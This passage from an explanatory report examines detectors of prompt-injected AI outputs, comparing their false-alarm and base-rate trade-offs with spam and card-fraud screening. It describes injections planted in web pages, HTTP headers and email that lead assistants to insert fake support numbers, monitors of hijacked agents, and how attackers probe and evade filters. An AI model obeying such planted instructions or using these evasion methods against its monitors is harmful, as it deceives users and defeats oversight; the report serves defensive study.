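| 1 in 2 | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.007% | 0.09% |

The base rate of manipulated answers can change quickly. If a criminal sends the same hidden instruction to every employee of a company, the rate for the company's assistant might rise from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100 within a morning. An alarm that would probably have been false the day before would then deserve much more attention.

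### Planted instructions on the web

The best evidence on how rare planted instructions are comes from web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They took the phrases from research papers and reports of attacks, then added variants by swapping in similar words. They found 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 (43 per cent) were real injections. Targeted searches of two other databases brought the totals to 31,206 matches and 15,387 real injections.

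A phrase counted as real only if it served as an instruction to an AI system, which excluded tutorials that merely quoted it. The researchers inspected a sample of 1,000 groups of similar matches to learn the common harmless types, applied those labels to matching groups, and opened representative pages in a browser. They then reviewed the rest one by one. Two people divided the work, with a cross-check of 200 entries from each.

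They made one exception, counting every match in HTTP headers, the technical lines a web server sends before a page, as real because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Headers accounted for at least 5,408 of the confirmed injections in Common Crawl. Outside the headers, only about 30 per cent of matches were real, which is a better guide to how a phrase search performs on page text.

The search still had a very low false-positive rate. It wrongly flagged about 10,700 of 1.2 billion pages, or 0.0009 per cent, well below the 0.008 per cent that the illustrative rule would need. Its precision was under half because real injections were about as rare as false alarms, at about eight pages in a million. Long phrases addressed to a model are evidently a far narrower sign than a phone number or the word "click". However, they appear in the material that the assistant reads and would seldom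 appear in its answer. The study also gives no detection rate, since the search could not find injections that used other wording.

Most of the 15,387 real injections had aims other than defrauding users. Khodayari and colleagues classed 8,894 as attempts to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish. They found that 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. Some injections had more than one aim. In tests of 13 models on such pages, smaller models reading plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8 per cent of the time. That rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the input included the page's structure.

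If an assistant read web pages at random and followed 8 per cent of the instructions it found there, fewer than one answer in a million would be affected, far below the illustrative figure of 100 in a million. But search results aren't random, and attackers can write pages for the questions people ask. The study also leaves out email, where planted text can reach the assistant without a search and the base rate could be much higher.

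The count also depends on what the researcher regards as an attack. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the security company Signals Corps scanned 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. If a rule had flagged every message to an AI agent, more than 99 per cent of its alarms would have been false. The company later scanned llms.txt files, which sites publish for AI models to read, and found two attempts among 113,457 sites.

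### Why accuracy misleads

Developers often test detectors on sets in which about half the texts are attacks. On such a set, the illustrative rule would be right 89 per cent of the time and the monitor 95 per cent, but in the million answers the rule raises twelve times as many false alarms as the monitor. Accuracy on a balanced set doesn't reflect this difference because it gives false alarms and missed attacks equal weight, while in this example ordinary answers are 9,999 times as common as manipulated ones.

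On a realistic mix, accuracy can also be highest for a detector that catches nothing. Among the million answers, the rule is 98.8 per cent accurate and the monitor 99.9 per cent, but a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99 per cent accurate. A similar problem can arise even when every entry is an attack, if few attacks succeed. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses entries from a public challenge in which contestants tried to manipulate an email assistant. Only 0.8 per cent of entries in one phase and 0.3 per cent in the next fully succeeded, so a program that always predicted failure would be over 99 per cent accurate.

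In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks in records of agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of each test set that mixed attacks with ordinary sessions. None of the evaluations tested what happened when that share changed.

They then tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's goal. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88 per cent of hijacked sessions in one benchmark and 3.8 per cent of ordinary ones. If half of all sessions were hijacked, it would classify 92 per cent of sessions correctly. If 2 per cent were hijacked, 32 per cent of its alarms would be correct, and if one in 10,000 were, about one alarm in 430 would be. With an open Llama model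 as the judge, just under 10 per cent of alarms would be correct if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked.

The false-positive rate depends on which harmless texts are in the test. At a 2 per cent base rate, one of the simpler detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had a precision of 11.7 per cent against plain harmless sessions, but 3.9 per cent against harmless sessions that were harder to tell from attacks. A company whose users do a lot of unusual but legitimate work could therefore get about three times as many false alarms for each correct one as in the plain test.

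### Suspicious words in harmless text

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure false alarms on harmless text that contains words common in attacks. They ranked words by how often they occurred in attacks and in ordinary prompts, and chose as trigger words those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, and people checked the results. NotInject has 339 texts, split equally among those with one, two and three trigger words. One is a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some computer code.

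The table compares the share of NotInject texts that each detector wrongly flagged with the share of attacks it caught in other datasets.

| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

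PromptGuard and Deepset appear to have learned something close to a list of forbidden words. LlamaGuard 3 avoids nearly all the false alarms but misses most attacks. These models are from 2024, and some of their successors are much better.

Li and Liu also tried to reduce false alarms in their own detector. They tested it on every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks, since no single word should count as one. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those words and retrained the detector from scratch. Its false alarm rate on NotInject fell from 36 to 13 per cent, and it caught slightly more attacks than before.

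The fix did not work on every kind of harmless text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested a detector called PIGuard, which gave exactly the same scores as Li and Liu's detector on every text Liu tried. PIGuard flagged 29.5 per cent of harmless outputs from the tools that agents use, such as calendars and banking programs. It gave the highest possible attack score to one that confirmed a password update.

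In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found the same limit in a more controlled test. Their best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, flagged 1.2 per cent of ordinary prompts, the same rate as Graham's "click" rule. But it flagged 48 per cent of the harmless security-related prompts the researchers wrote and 31 per cent of those they collected from public datasets. They then added to its training data 419 harmless examples written in much the same way as their own test prompts. False alarms on their own prompts almost disappeared, but the rate for the public prompts stayed at 31 per cent.

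Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem either, because the detector gave about a third of the harmless security prompts an attack score of 0.9 or more. No threshold for any of the three trained detectors brought false alarms on the public prompts down to 10 per cent while keeping overall performance high.

Hand-written rules had the same weakness, though to a lesser degree. Shire and Kim's keyword patterns raised no false alarms on ordinary prompts but caught only 3.5 per cent of attacks. The patterns flagged 23 per cent of the harmless security prompts overall, compared with 38 per cent for the DeBERTa model. Like the phrase search in Google's web scan, they picked up text that merely discusses attacks.

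Later tests place trigger words in more realistic settings. *CAPTURE* (2025), for example, puts them in harmless requests to applications in six fields. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, suggest that the usual training method partly causes false alarms, because a model that has to predict only a verdict can rely on a few striking words. They found that in existing guard models for harmful content, the phrase "credit card details" could dominate the verdict, and moving it within a prompt could reverse the verdict. Their alternative method chooses whichever label, safe or unsafe, better explains the whole text. They report that it raises fewer false alarms on prompts with alarming words.

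### Bookings, support answers and security notices

Liu measured how false alarms affect whole tasks. He replayed the correct steps for tasks in two benchmarks with no attacker present, so every alarm was false. One benchmark covers office work, travel, banking and chat. The other simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

| Detector | Office, travel, banking and chat: outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | Retail and airline: outputs flagged | Tasks stopped |
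| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

False alarms affect a larger share of tasks than of outputs because one false alarm is enough to stop a task. If a task has n outputs, each with a false-positive rate of f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The tasks in the first benchmark have 3.5 outputs on average, so a false-positive rate of 30 per cent would stop about 71 per cent of them, close to the 69 per cent that Liu found for ProtectAI v2.

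That detector flagged only 0.5 per cent of web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails, so a company that tested it on ordinary prose would not have foreseen its false alarms on airline records. Formatting caused some of the false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from the outputs, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate in one test fell from 20 to 6.7 per cent. The good results for Horizon-Labs and Prompt Guard 2 show that heavy false alarms are avoidable, at least in simulations with tidy data.

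These detectors examined what the agent read. A red-flag rule that examines the agent's answers would have trouble with the same kinds of work for a different reason, namely that legitimate answers can contain the features it flags. A support answer often consists of a phone number or a link. A summary of a changed flight may contain a link, a deadline and a booking reference that resembles a phone number. A genuine notice about a blocked card contains nearly everything Figueroa's filter looks for.

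An average false-positive rate can hide how concentrated the false alarms are. Suppose that 20,000 of the million answers are summaries of genuine security notices. A monitor that flagged 5 per cent of them and no other ordinary answer would raise 1,000 false alarms. Its overall false-positive rate would still be 0.1 per cent, but all the harm would fall on people with a real security problem.

### Blocking, redacting, warning and reviewing

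How precise a detector needs to be depends on what happens after an alarm. If the assistant blocks the answer, the user gets nothing. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing the request, whereas text that a filter blocks never reaches the model. With the illustrative rates, the rule blocks 150 ordinary answers for each manipulated one, so blocking is worthwhile only if a manipulated answer does at least 150 times as much harm as the loss of an ordinary one. For the monitor, the figure is about 11.

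Graham thought that for most users, losing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad as receiving spam. That favours caution in blocking, but spam is mostly a nuisance. A fake security warning that leads someone to give away a password could easily be 150 times as bad as a missing newsletter summary. That ratio is harder to justify if the missing summary was about a cancelled flight.

Redaction removes the suspicious link or number and leaves the rest. A false alarm then does little harm if the user can find the contact details elsewhere. A customer with a blocked card, for example, can use the number printed on the card, which is also safer. But a support answer may be useless without its number, and redaction doesn't protect against a false statement that contains no link or number to remove.

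A warning leaves the whole answer in place, so a false alarm only takes some of the user's time and causes some worry. But a warning protects only the users who heed it, and if 149 of every 150 warnings are false, users have good reason to stop reading them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists reduced trust in the safeguard among the harms of false positives, along with interrupted work and added expense. A warning may therefore be reasonable when one in 12 warnings is correct, where blocking would be too drastic, but it is hard to defend when only one in 150 is correct.

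Human review can correct the detector's mistakes, but it takes time and exposes private messages to a stranger. At one minute per alarm, the rule's alarms would take about 200 hours to review and the monitor's about 18. The user also has to wait, and a notice that a flight leaves in two hours is useless if it arrives the next day. Liu counts a task as lost whether the system drops the flagged output or stops to ask a human.

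A better detector makes fewer mistakes, but each one may be harder to notice. Graham observed that users of a very good spam filter are more likely to ignore everything it catches, including the occasional legitimate email. Someone who reads 1,000 summaries a year would lose about 12 ordinary ones to the illustrative rule and one to the monitor. After a few losses, someone using the rule would probably learn to check the original emails, but someone using the monitor might never suspect that anything was missing, especially if the assistant drops the summary silently and has no equivalent of a spam folder.

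## Fraud detection and the limits of human review

Banks also have to find a few harmful items among many harmless ones, and they have long relied on people to check what their detectors flag. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) studies how detectors work when investigators can check only a few alerts a day. It uses two collections of European online card payments, more than 75 million payments in all, of which about 0.2 per cent were fraudulent.

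### How a card company screens payments

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe five stages, based on the system of a company they worked with:

1. Basic checks cover the PIN, the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. A payment that fails any of them goes no further.
2. Blocking rules, written by hand, refuse payments that look clearly fraudulent, such as an online purchase from an unsecured website. They have to be fast and raise very few false alarms, because each one turns a customer away.
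3. Scoring rules, also written by hand, compare an authorised payment with the card's history. A payment might get a fraud score of 0.95 if the previous one took place on another continent less than an hour before. Other rules can look at the amount or at how many payments the card has made that day.
4. A learned model combines many such features to estimate the probability of fraud.
5. Investigators call the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments and label each payment as genuine or fraudulent. If they find fraud, they block the card.

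The sample rules are illustrations, since the company keeps its real ones secret. The first two stages can stop a payment, but the others come after the company has authorised it, so they can only limit the damage, like a warning that reaches a user who has already read a manipulated answer.

### Which alerts to check

On a hypothetical day, 100 frauds occur and two detectors each raise 1,000 alerts. Investigators have time for 100 checks and start with the highest-scoring alerts.

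| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frauds among all 1,000 alerts | 60 | 80 |
| Precision over all alerts | 6% | 8% |
| Frauds among the top 100 alerts | 40 | 25 |
| Precision among the top 100 | 40% | 25% |

Detector B has the higher detection rate and the higher overall precision, but the investigators find 15 more frauds with detector A. They never get to the other 900 alerts, so the useful measure is precision among the k alerts they can check:

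precision at k = frauds among the k highest-ranked alerts / k

A bank with enough staff to check all 1,000 alerts should choose detector B.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer to count cards instead of payments, because one call to a cardholder can settle several payments. They also adjust for days with little fraud. If investigators check 100 cards on a day when only 50 are fraudulent, even a perfect ranking would find only 50, so finding 40 is 80 per cent of the best possible result.

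Precision can fall steeply further down the list. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, tested this with the Bank of England on simulated payments in 2025. In the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, 5 per cent of the flagged accounts were legitimate when the model flagged only the 500 riskiest. At the other extreme, it found 51 per cent of the illicit accounts, but 73 per cent of those it flagged were legitimate. (The project calls these figures false-positive rates, although they are shares of the alarms, not of the legitimate accounts.)

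When reviewers can check only some of the alarms raised on an assistant's answers, a detector that produces a score is more useful. At the illustrative rates in the previous section, reviewers would find about eight manipulated answers by checking 100 of the monitor's alarms at random, and fewer than one by checking 100 of the red-flag rule's. They could find considerably more by checking the monitor's highest-scoring alarms first, but the rule has no scores to rank its alarms by.

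Reviewers also have to reach an alert in time. Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, completes transfers in seconds. The paying bank can't reverse them, but it can hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, simulated a team of analysts working under this deadline. Transfers still unchecked at the deadline went through. Under one fixed rule, 52 per cent of alerts expired before anyone dealt with them. When the researchers kept total working hours the same but matched shifts to when alerts arrived, 2 per cent expired.

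The best rule also depended on team size. A rule with fixed thresholds did better than one that accounted for the queue, but it lost this advantage when the researchers halved the number of analysts. A company that held an assistant's answers for review would have even less time, because the user would be waiting. It would also have to decide whether to release or withhold an answer that nobody had checked.

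### Labels that arrive late

A learned model needs labelled examples, and investigators can supply only a few each day. Other labels come later from customers, who may not notice a fraud until they read their statement, and who must then go through a formal dispute. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the company treats it as genuine, so a fraud that the customer overlooks enters the training data labelled as genuine. Customers' habits and criminals' methods also change, so the late labels may describe outdated patterns.

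To measure the effect, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues replayed the payments day by day. They assumed that investigators checked 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week. Each day they retrained several models on different sets of labels. The table shows average results for payments from August 2014 to May 2015. The last column gives the chance that a model ranks a random fraud above a random genuine payment.

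| Labels used for training | Alerts that were fraud | Checked cards that were fraudulent | Fraud ranked above genuine payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 32% | 87% |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 94% |
| Both, in one model | 61% | 25% | 91% |
| Both, in two models with averaged scores | 77% | 37% | 94% |
| Every label from the past week | 63% | 30% | 96% |

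No company could achieve the model in the last row, which assumes that someone correctly labels every payment immediately. That model ranked payments best overall, but it was clearly worse at filling the investigators' list than the model trained only on their labels. Investigators see only the most suspicious payments, so a model trained on their labels learns to separate frauds from genuine payments that look like frauds. When the researchers trained one model on all the labels, the late labels outweighed the investigators' few. Training two models and averaging their scores avoided this.

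Late labels alone did little to keep a model current. In a second test, where these labels took 15 days to arrive, 23 per cent of the checked cards were fraudulent when the researchers never updated the model. The figure was 24 per cent for a model updated with only late labels and 38 per cent for the averaged pair. The pair had twice as many days of investigators' labels as in the first test, which probably made up for the longer delay.

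### Labels only for what was flagged

The investigators' labels are a biased sample because they check only the payments the detector scores highest. If the detector gives a new kind of fraud low scores, investigators don't see it, and their labels give the next model no examples of it. The results above suggest that this bias does little harm at the top of the list, and may even help there. But those results come from a system in which customers eventually report much of what the investigators miss. Adding those reports through a second model raised the share of alerts that were fraud from 73 to 77 per cent.

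A standard statistical correction did not remove the bias. It gives more weight to training examples that were unlikely to enter the sample, so that the sample better represents the whole population. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the model trained on investigators' labels, the share of alerts that were fraud fell from 73 to 68 per cent. They explain that the most suspicious payments are the most likely to be in the sample, so the correction gives the least weight to the examples that matter most. They also had to use a different version of the learning method, which may account for some of the drop.

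Blocking creates another gap in the labels. As *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out, a purchase can turn out to be fraudulent only if the bank did not decline it. A blocking rule that is usually wrong could stay in use for a long time because its mistakes never appear among the confirmed genuine payments.

One remedy is to check some unflagged items at random. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues thought that companies would not accept this, since it takes investigators away from probable frauds. But the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a 2026 white paper on money laundering, recommends checking some cases that score below the threshold. It warns that the samples are usually small and that staff often review them less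 thoroughly than real alerts.

Small samples would be a serious problem when reviewing an assistant's answers. The illustrative monitor missed 10 manipulated answers among the nearly one million it did not flag. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of those at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the 10. Checking answers that scored just below the threshold should work better, but it would not reveal an attack that the monitor scored as ordinary.

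Keeping the alerts that reviewers have cleared takes relatively little effort and can improve a fraud detection model. In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) trained models on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. With cleared alerts in the training data, the model ranked a random suspicious transaction above a random harmless one 91 per cent of the time. Without them, but with the same number of training examples, the figure was 85 per cent. When the researchers tested only on transactions that had raised an alert, the figures were 82 per cent with cleared alerts in training and 71 per cent without. They suggest that some banks leave cleared alerts out of training simply because nobody stored them.

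### Rules against learned models

Jullum and colleagues also compared their model with the existing system at the bank DNB. There, hand-written rules raise alerts, staff clear those that look legitimate, and experienced inspectors decide which remaining cases to report to the authorities. The model had to predict which transactions the bank would report. The test set, from the second half of 2016, contained 147 reported transactions, 2,410 alerts the bank had cleared and 2,410 ordinary transactions that had raised no alert.

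With the model, staff could have found 95 per cent of the reported transactions by checking 36 per cent fewer transactions than with the rules, and 80 per cent by checking 51 per cent fewer. These are large savings, measured on a real bank's data, but the test had two important limits. Every reported transaction had first triggered one of the bank's rules, so the test could not show whether the model would find money laundering that the rules had missed. The test also contained too few ordinary transactions to measure a very low false-positive rate. Jullum and colleagues expect slightly better results with a realistic proportion of ordinary transactions, because most of these are easy to recognise. Even so, their test is better evidence for using a model to sort the rules' alerts than for replacing the rules.

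Researchers can count the crimes that rules miss in a simulation, because they know where every crime was planted. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* simulated payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries and planted money-laundering schemes in the data. When each financial institution used only its own data, rules found at most 25 per cent of the launderers, and learned models found more than twice as many. Most of the models trained on labelled examples also raised about 40 per cent fewer false alarms. But the project assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time and that no data are missing, and both assumptions favour learned models. The project also reported that detection could improve by up to three times, but that figure combines the gains from learned models with those from sharing data between institutions.

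Both comparisons agree with the email tests, in which SpamAssassin's rules missed several times as much spam as its word statistics did. The size of the learned methods' advantage is much less certain, because one comparison took its labels from the rules' own alerts and the other used simulated crimes.

### Why banks still use rules

Banks, like Google with Gemini, keep rules partly because they are quick to change. Investigators can add a rule for a new fraud, perhaps within hours, and remove one that raises too many false alarms. The card company that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe retrains its learned model at the end of each day, but retraining helps only once there are enough labelled examples of the new fraud.

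Learned models can still detect some fraud that uses new methods. In Project Hertha, models trained on labelled cases found 48 per cent of the accounts in familiar kinds of scheme and 31 per cent of those in kinds missing from their training data. Models that flagged unusual behaviour without using labels found only 5 per cent of the accounts in the new kinds. A bank with no labelled cases therefore has good reason to start with rules.

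Rules are also easier to audit than learned models. The Dutch Banking Association gives the example of a rule that flags any cash deposit above €10,000. An auditor can see which risk the rule addresses and check past deposits to confirm that it worked. With a learned model, the bank has to estimate how much each feature contributed to a score and then link those features to particular risks. The association considers this feasible, but it takes more work and leaves more room for dispute.

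Bank staff can explain a rule to a customer more easily than a score based on hundreds of features. "Your card was used on two continents within an hour" is a reason the customer can understand and correct. But banks may not want to give the reason, because a criminal could use it to avoid the rule. In Norway, a bank that reports a transaction for suspected money laundering does not tell the customer. The clarity of rules may therefore help auditors and investigators more than customers.

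Rules still take a lot of work to maintain. Jullum and colleagues call keeping them up to date and deciding how to weigh them "a Sisyphean task". Different experts also write different rules, and a rule can catch only the kinds of fraud its author already knows about.

### How AI answers differ from payments

A card payment records the amount, time, place and seller in fixed fields, and the card's history shows what is normal for that customer. An assistant's answer is free text, and a user may ask about something new every day. An unfamiliar phone number in an answer is therefore much weaker evidence of manipulation than a payment from a country the cardholder has never visited is of fraud.

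A bigger difference is that card fraud is easier to confirm than a manipulated AI output. A cardholder usually knows whether they made a payment, and missing money gives them a reason to complain. Someone who buys an inferior product because a planted instruction made an assistant recommend it may never suspect anything. Even a person who loses money to a fake support line may blame the caller and not think to report the AI summary that gave them the number.

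Money laundering is the closer parallel, because it often has no victim who will notice and complain. Banks rarely learn whether a suspect was guilty, so Jullum and colleagues trained their model to predict what inspectors would report. Their results therefore measure how well the model agrees with the inspectors, even if some of the inspectors' reports were mistaken. A monitor trained on reviewers' opinions of an assistant's answers would have the same weakness.

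Reviewers of answers do have one advantage over a bank's investigators. If the company has kept the email behind a suspicious summary, they can look for a hidden instruction without calling anyone, even when a filter blocked the summary. But this helps only with the answers they check, and for the rest, the company would lack the late reports that improved the card-fraud models. It could plant its own test attacks, whose labels it would know from the start, but these would cover only the kinds of attack its staff had thought of.

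## How attackers adapt to a filter

A criminal who notices that a filter is blocking a message can change the message and resend it the same day, while a company's own test attacks stay the same until someone rewrites them.

### Knowledge, attempts and feedback

An adaptive attacker's success depends on what they know about the detector, how many attempts they can make, and what they learn from each one. They may know nothing about the detector, know only its type (for instance, that it looks for urgent phrases), or have a copy of every rule and weight. They may get one attempt or thousands. After each attempt, they may learn nothing, find out whether the message passed, or see the detector's score.

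An attacker who emails strangers a hidden instruction to put a phone number in an assistant's summary learns little if nobody calls. A filter may have blocked the summary, the assistant may have ignored the instruction, or the recipients may never have asked for a summary. But anyone can open an account with a public assistant, send the email to themselves and see whether the instruction worked. They can repeat this many times, possibly against the same filter that protects the victims.

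Let x be the message the attacker would most like to deliver and x′ an altered version. If B(x′) is what the altered version earns when it reaches a victim, and W(x, x′) is the cost of altering it, the attacker looks for the x′ with the highest value of

B(x′) − W(x, x′)

among all the versions that the filter passes. If even the best of these is negative, the attacker gives up. Taking the urgent wording out of a false security warning costs almost no effort and may lower B only a little. Taking out the phone number lowers B to zero, unless the attacker finds another channel.

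A spammer writes the text that a filter examines. An attacker who plants an instruction to manipulate an assistant's answers has less control over that text, because the assistant writes it, and changing the instruction may not change the answer in the way the attacker wants.

### A game between a spammer and a filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this problem into a formal game, and they knew of no earlier systematic treatment. Their filter is naive Bayesian, like Graham's. It adds up a contribution from each word, roughly

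ln(share of spam with the word / share of ordinary mail with the word)

and flags the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer moves next and looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. In the experiments, getting a message through was worth 20 units to the spammer and adding a word cost 1.

Suppose a message scores 6 points above the threshold. A word that appears in 1 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of ordinary mail lowers the score by about 2.3, so the spammer adds three such words and the message gets through. If the best available words appear in 9 per cent of spam and 11 per cent of ordinary mail, the spammer needs nearly 30 of them. Adding that many takes more effort than the message is worth, so the spammer doesn't try.

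Then the filter's owner replies. The owner knows the spammer's costs and can therefore work out, for any message x′, which spam messages the spammer would have disguised as exactly that one. The new filter adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | disguised spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

An innocent-looking message becomes suspicious if it is the cheapest disguise for a lot of common spam.

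Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 ordinary messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed.

| Spammer's move | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94 | |
| Adds words at a fixed cost each | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

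Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, and the new filter undid almost all of the damage. It also raised at most one false alarm, compared with two for the ordinary filter. If a spammer disguises every message, a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be genuine.

These results depend on assumptions that favour the new filter. Each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows every probability in the original filter but does not realise that the owner has changed it in response. The new filter therefore faces a spammer who adapts only once, in exactly the way the owner predicted.

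When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, the spammer added the words that the filter rated most innocent. The filter learned to stop rating them as innocent, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then rated them as innocent again and the spammer went back to them, so the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels.

### Whether rules are easier to evade

Hand-written rules seem easier to attack because there are few of them, an attacker may be able to read them, and they stay the same until someone edits them. A learned filter may have hundreds of thousands of weights that nobody outside the company that runs it has seen.

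Spammers have exploited filters whose rules they can read. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues examined data from 16 servers behind Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers that spammers rented. Each server that controlled the network ran every new message through its own copy of the spam filter SpamAssassin, and the customer could revise the message until it passed. A private copy let spammers test repeatedly without the people who run the real filters seeing the attempts. But the copy would not have contained the word statistics that a recipient's own filter had learned from the recipient's mail.

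Attackers can also probe a filter whose weights they cannot read. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One filter was naive Bayesian, and the other used maximum entropy, a method that fits all the weights together. Lowd and Meek then measured how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

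| Attempts against the filter | Words needed, naive Bayesian | Words needed, maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 | 59 | 20 |
| More than 60,000 | 29 | 9 |

Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than the other filter, but it was easier to evade once the attacker could test messages against it. Training had given some innocent words very large weights. The filters had almost 290,000 features, too many for their owner to pick out the dangerous ones by eye. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words.

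Both filters flagged 10 per cent of ordinary mail in this test, partly because users had labelled some messages wrongly. A stricter threshold might stop more of these attacks, but it would also flag more ordinary mail. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a looser threshold, which flagged 5 per cent of ordinary mail, the filters were easier to evade.

Lowd and Meek showed in *Adversarial Learning* that attackers can efficiently learn enough about any linear filter, which adds up weighted features, to evade it. SpamAssassin also adds up weighted rules, so attackers can probe a filter like it in the same way even if its rules are secret.

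Adding innocent words to a message doesn't evade a rule that flags a single feature, such as a phone number. Even an attacker who knows the rule perfectly may be unable to remove the number without defeating the purpose of the attack. A rule against urgent phrases is much easier to evade, since a language model can rewrite the message in a calmer tone.

The claim that rules are easier to evade holds for rules about wording, but it is doubtful for rules about channels if the detector recognises every form a channel can take. EchoLeak succeeded because Microsoft's detector missed at least one. Padding also works better in spam than in an assistant's answer. A spammer can hide 100 extra words at the bottom of an email, but an attacker would have to make the assistant write them into a summary, where they might make the user suspicious.

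### How long a warning sign lasts

In 2006 Pu and Webb ran SpamAssassin's tests on a large archive of spam and recorded how often each test matched from month to month, to track which features of spam survived. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, 236 of the 495 features (48 per cent) fell to zero or close to it, while 64 (13 per cent) held steady to the end of the study. The other 195 fluctuated or showed a mixture of patterns.

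Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 spam messages that reached South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007. They classed 51 per cent of the warning signs as extinct and 31 per cent as persistent. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own and counted a sign as extinct even if it had been absent all along. They also used a different version of SpamAssassin. In both studies, about half of the warning signs were useless within a few years, but the share that lasted differed.

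A feature can disappear for reasons unrelated to any filter. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes a flood of spam in April 2003 that advertised playing cards with pictures of Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign soon ended, and most of its vocabulary stopped being a useful sign of spam.

*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) tried to isolate the effect of filters by comparing spam from before and after each new release of SpamAssassin. The researchers ran six releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages. Most spam features became rarer after a release that could detect them, but some became more common.

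| Feature | Share of spam before the release | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name suggests a temporary address | 1% | 7% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |

A spammer can easily stop using capitals in a subject line. Temporary addresses are typical of home computers, so spammers who depended on hijacked home computers would have found it much harder to stop using these addresses. A pharmacy spammer also has some reason to mention drugs. Dalvi's game would explain this pattern by how hard each change is for the spammer, although Guerra and colleagues did not measure that.

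They conclude that spammers noticed when a filter had begun to detect a trick. Every release except the oldest was better at matching spam from the year before its release than spam from any other year. But this may be partly because developers write rules for the spam they have just seen, as with the ageing rules in Cormack and Lynam's test.

Many spammers did not adapt. In 2010, about 40 per cent of spam matched an older release of the filter better than the newest one. Guerra and colleagues suggest that these spammers had old software or still believed in their old methods. An old rule can be worth keeping even after the most skilled attackers have found a way around it, and a filter that concentrates on new tricks may stop catching old ones.

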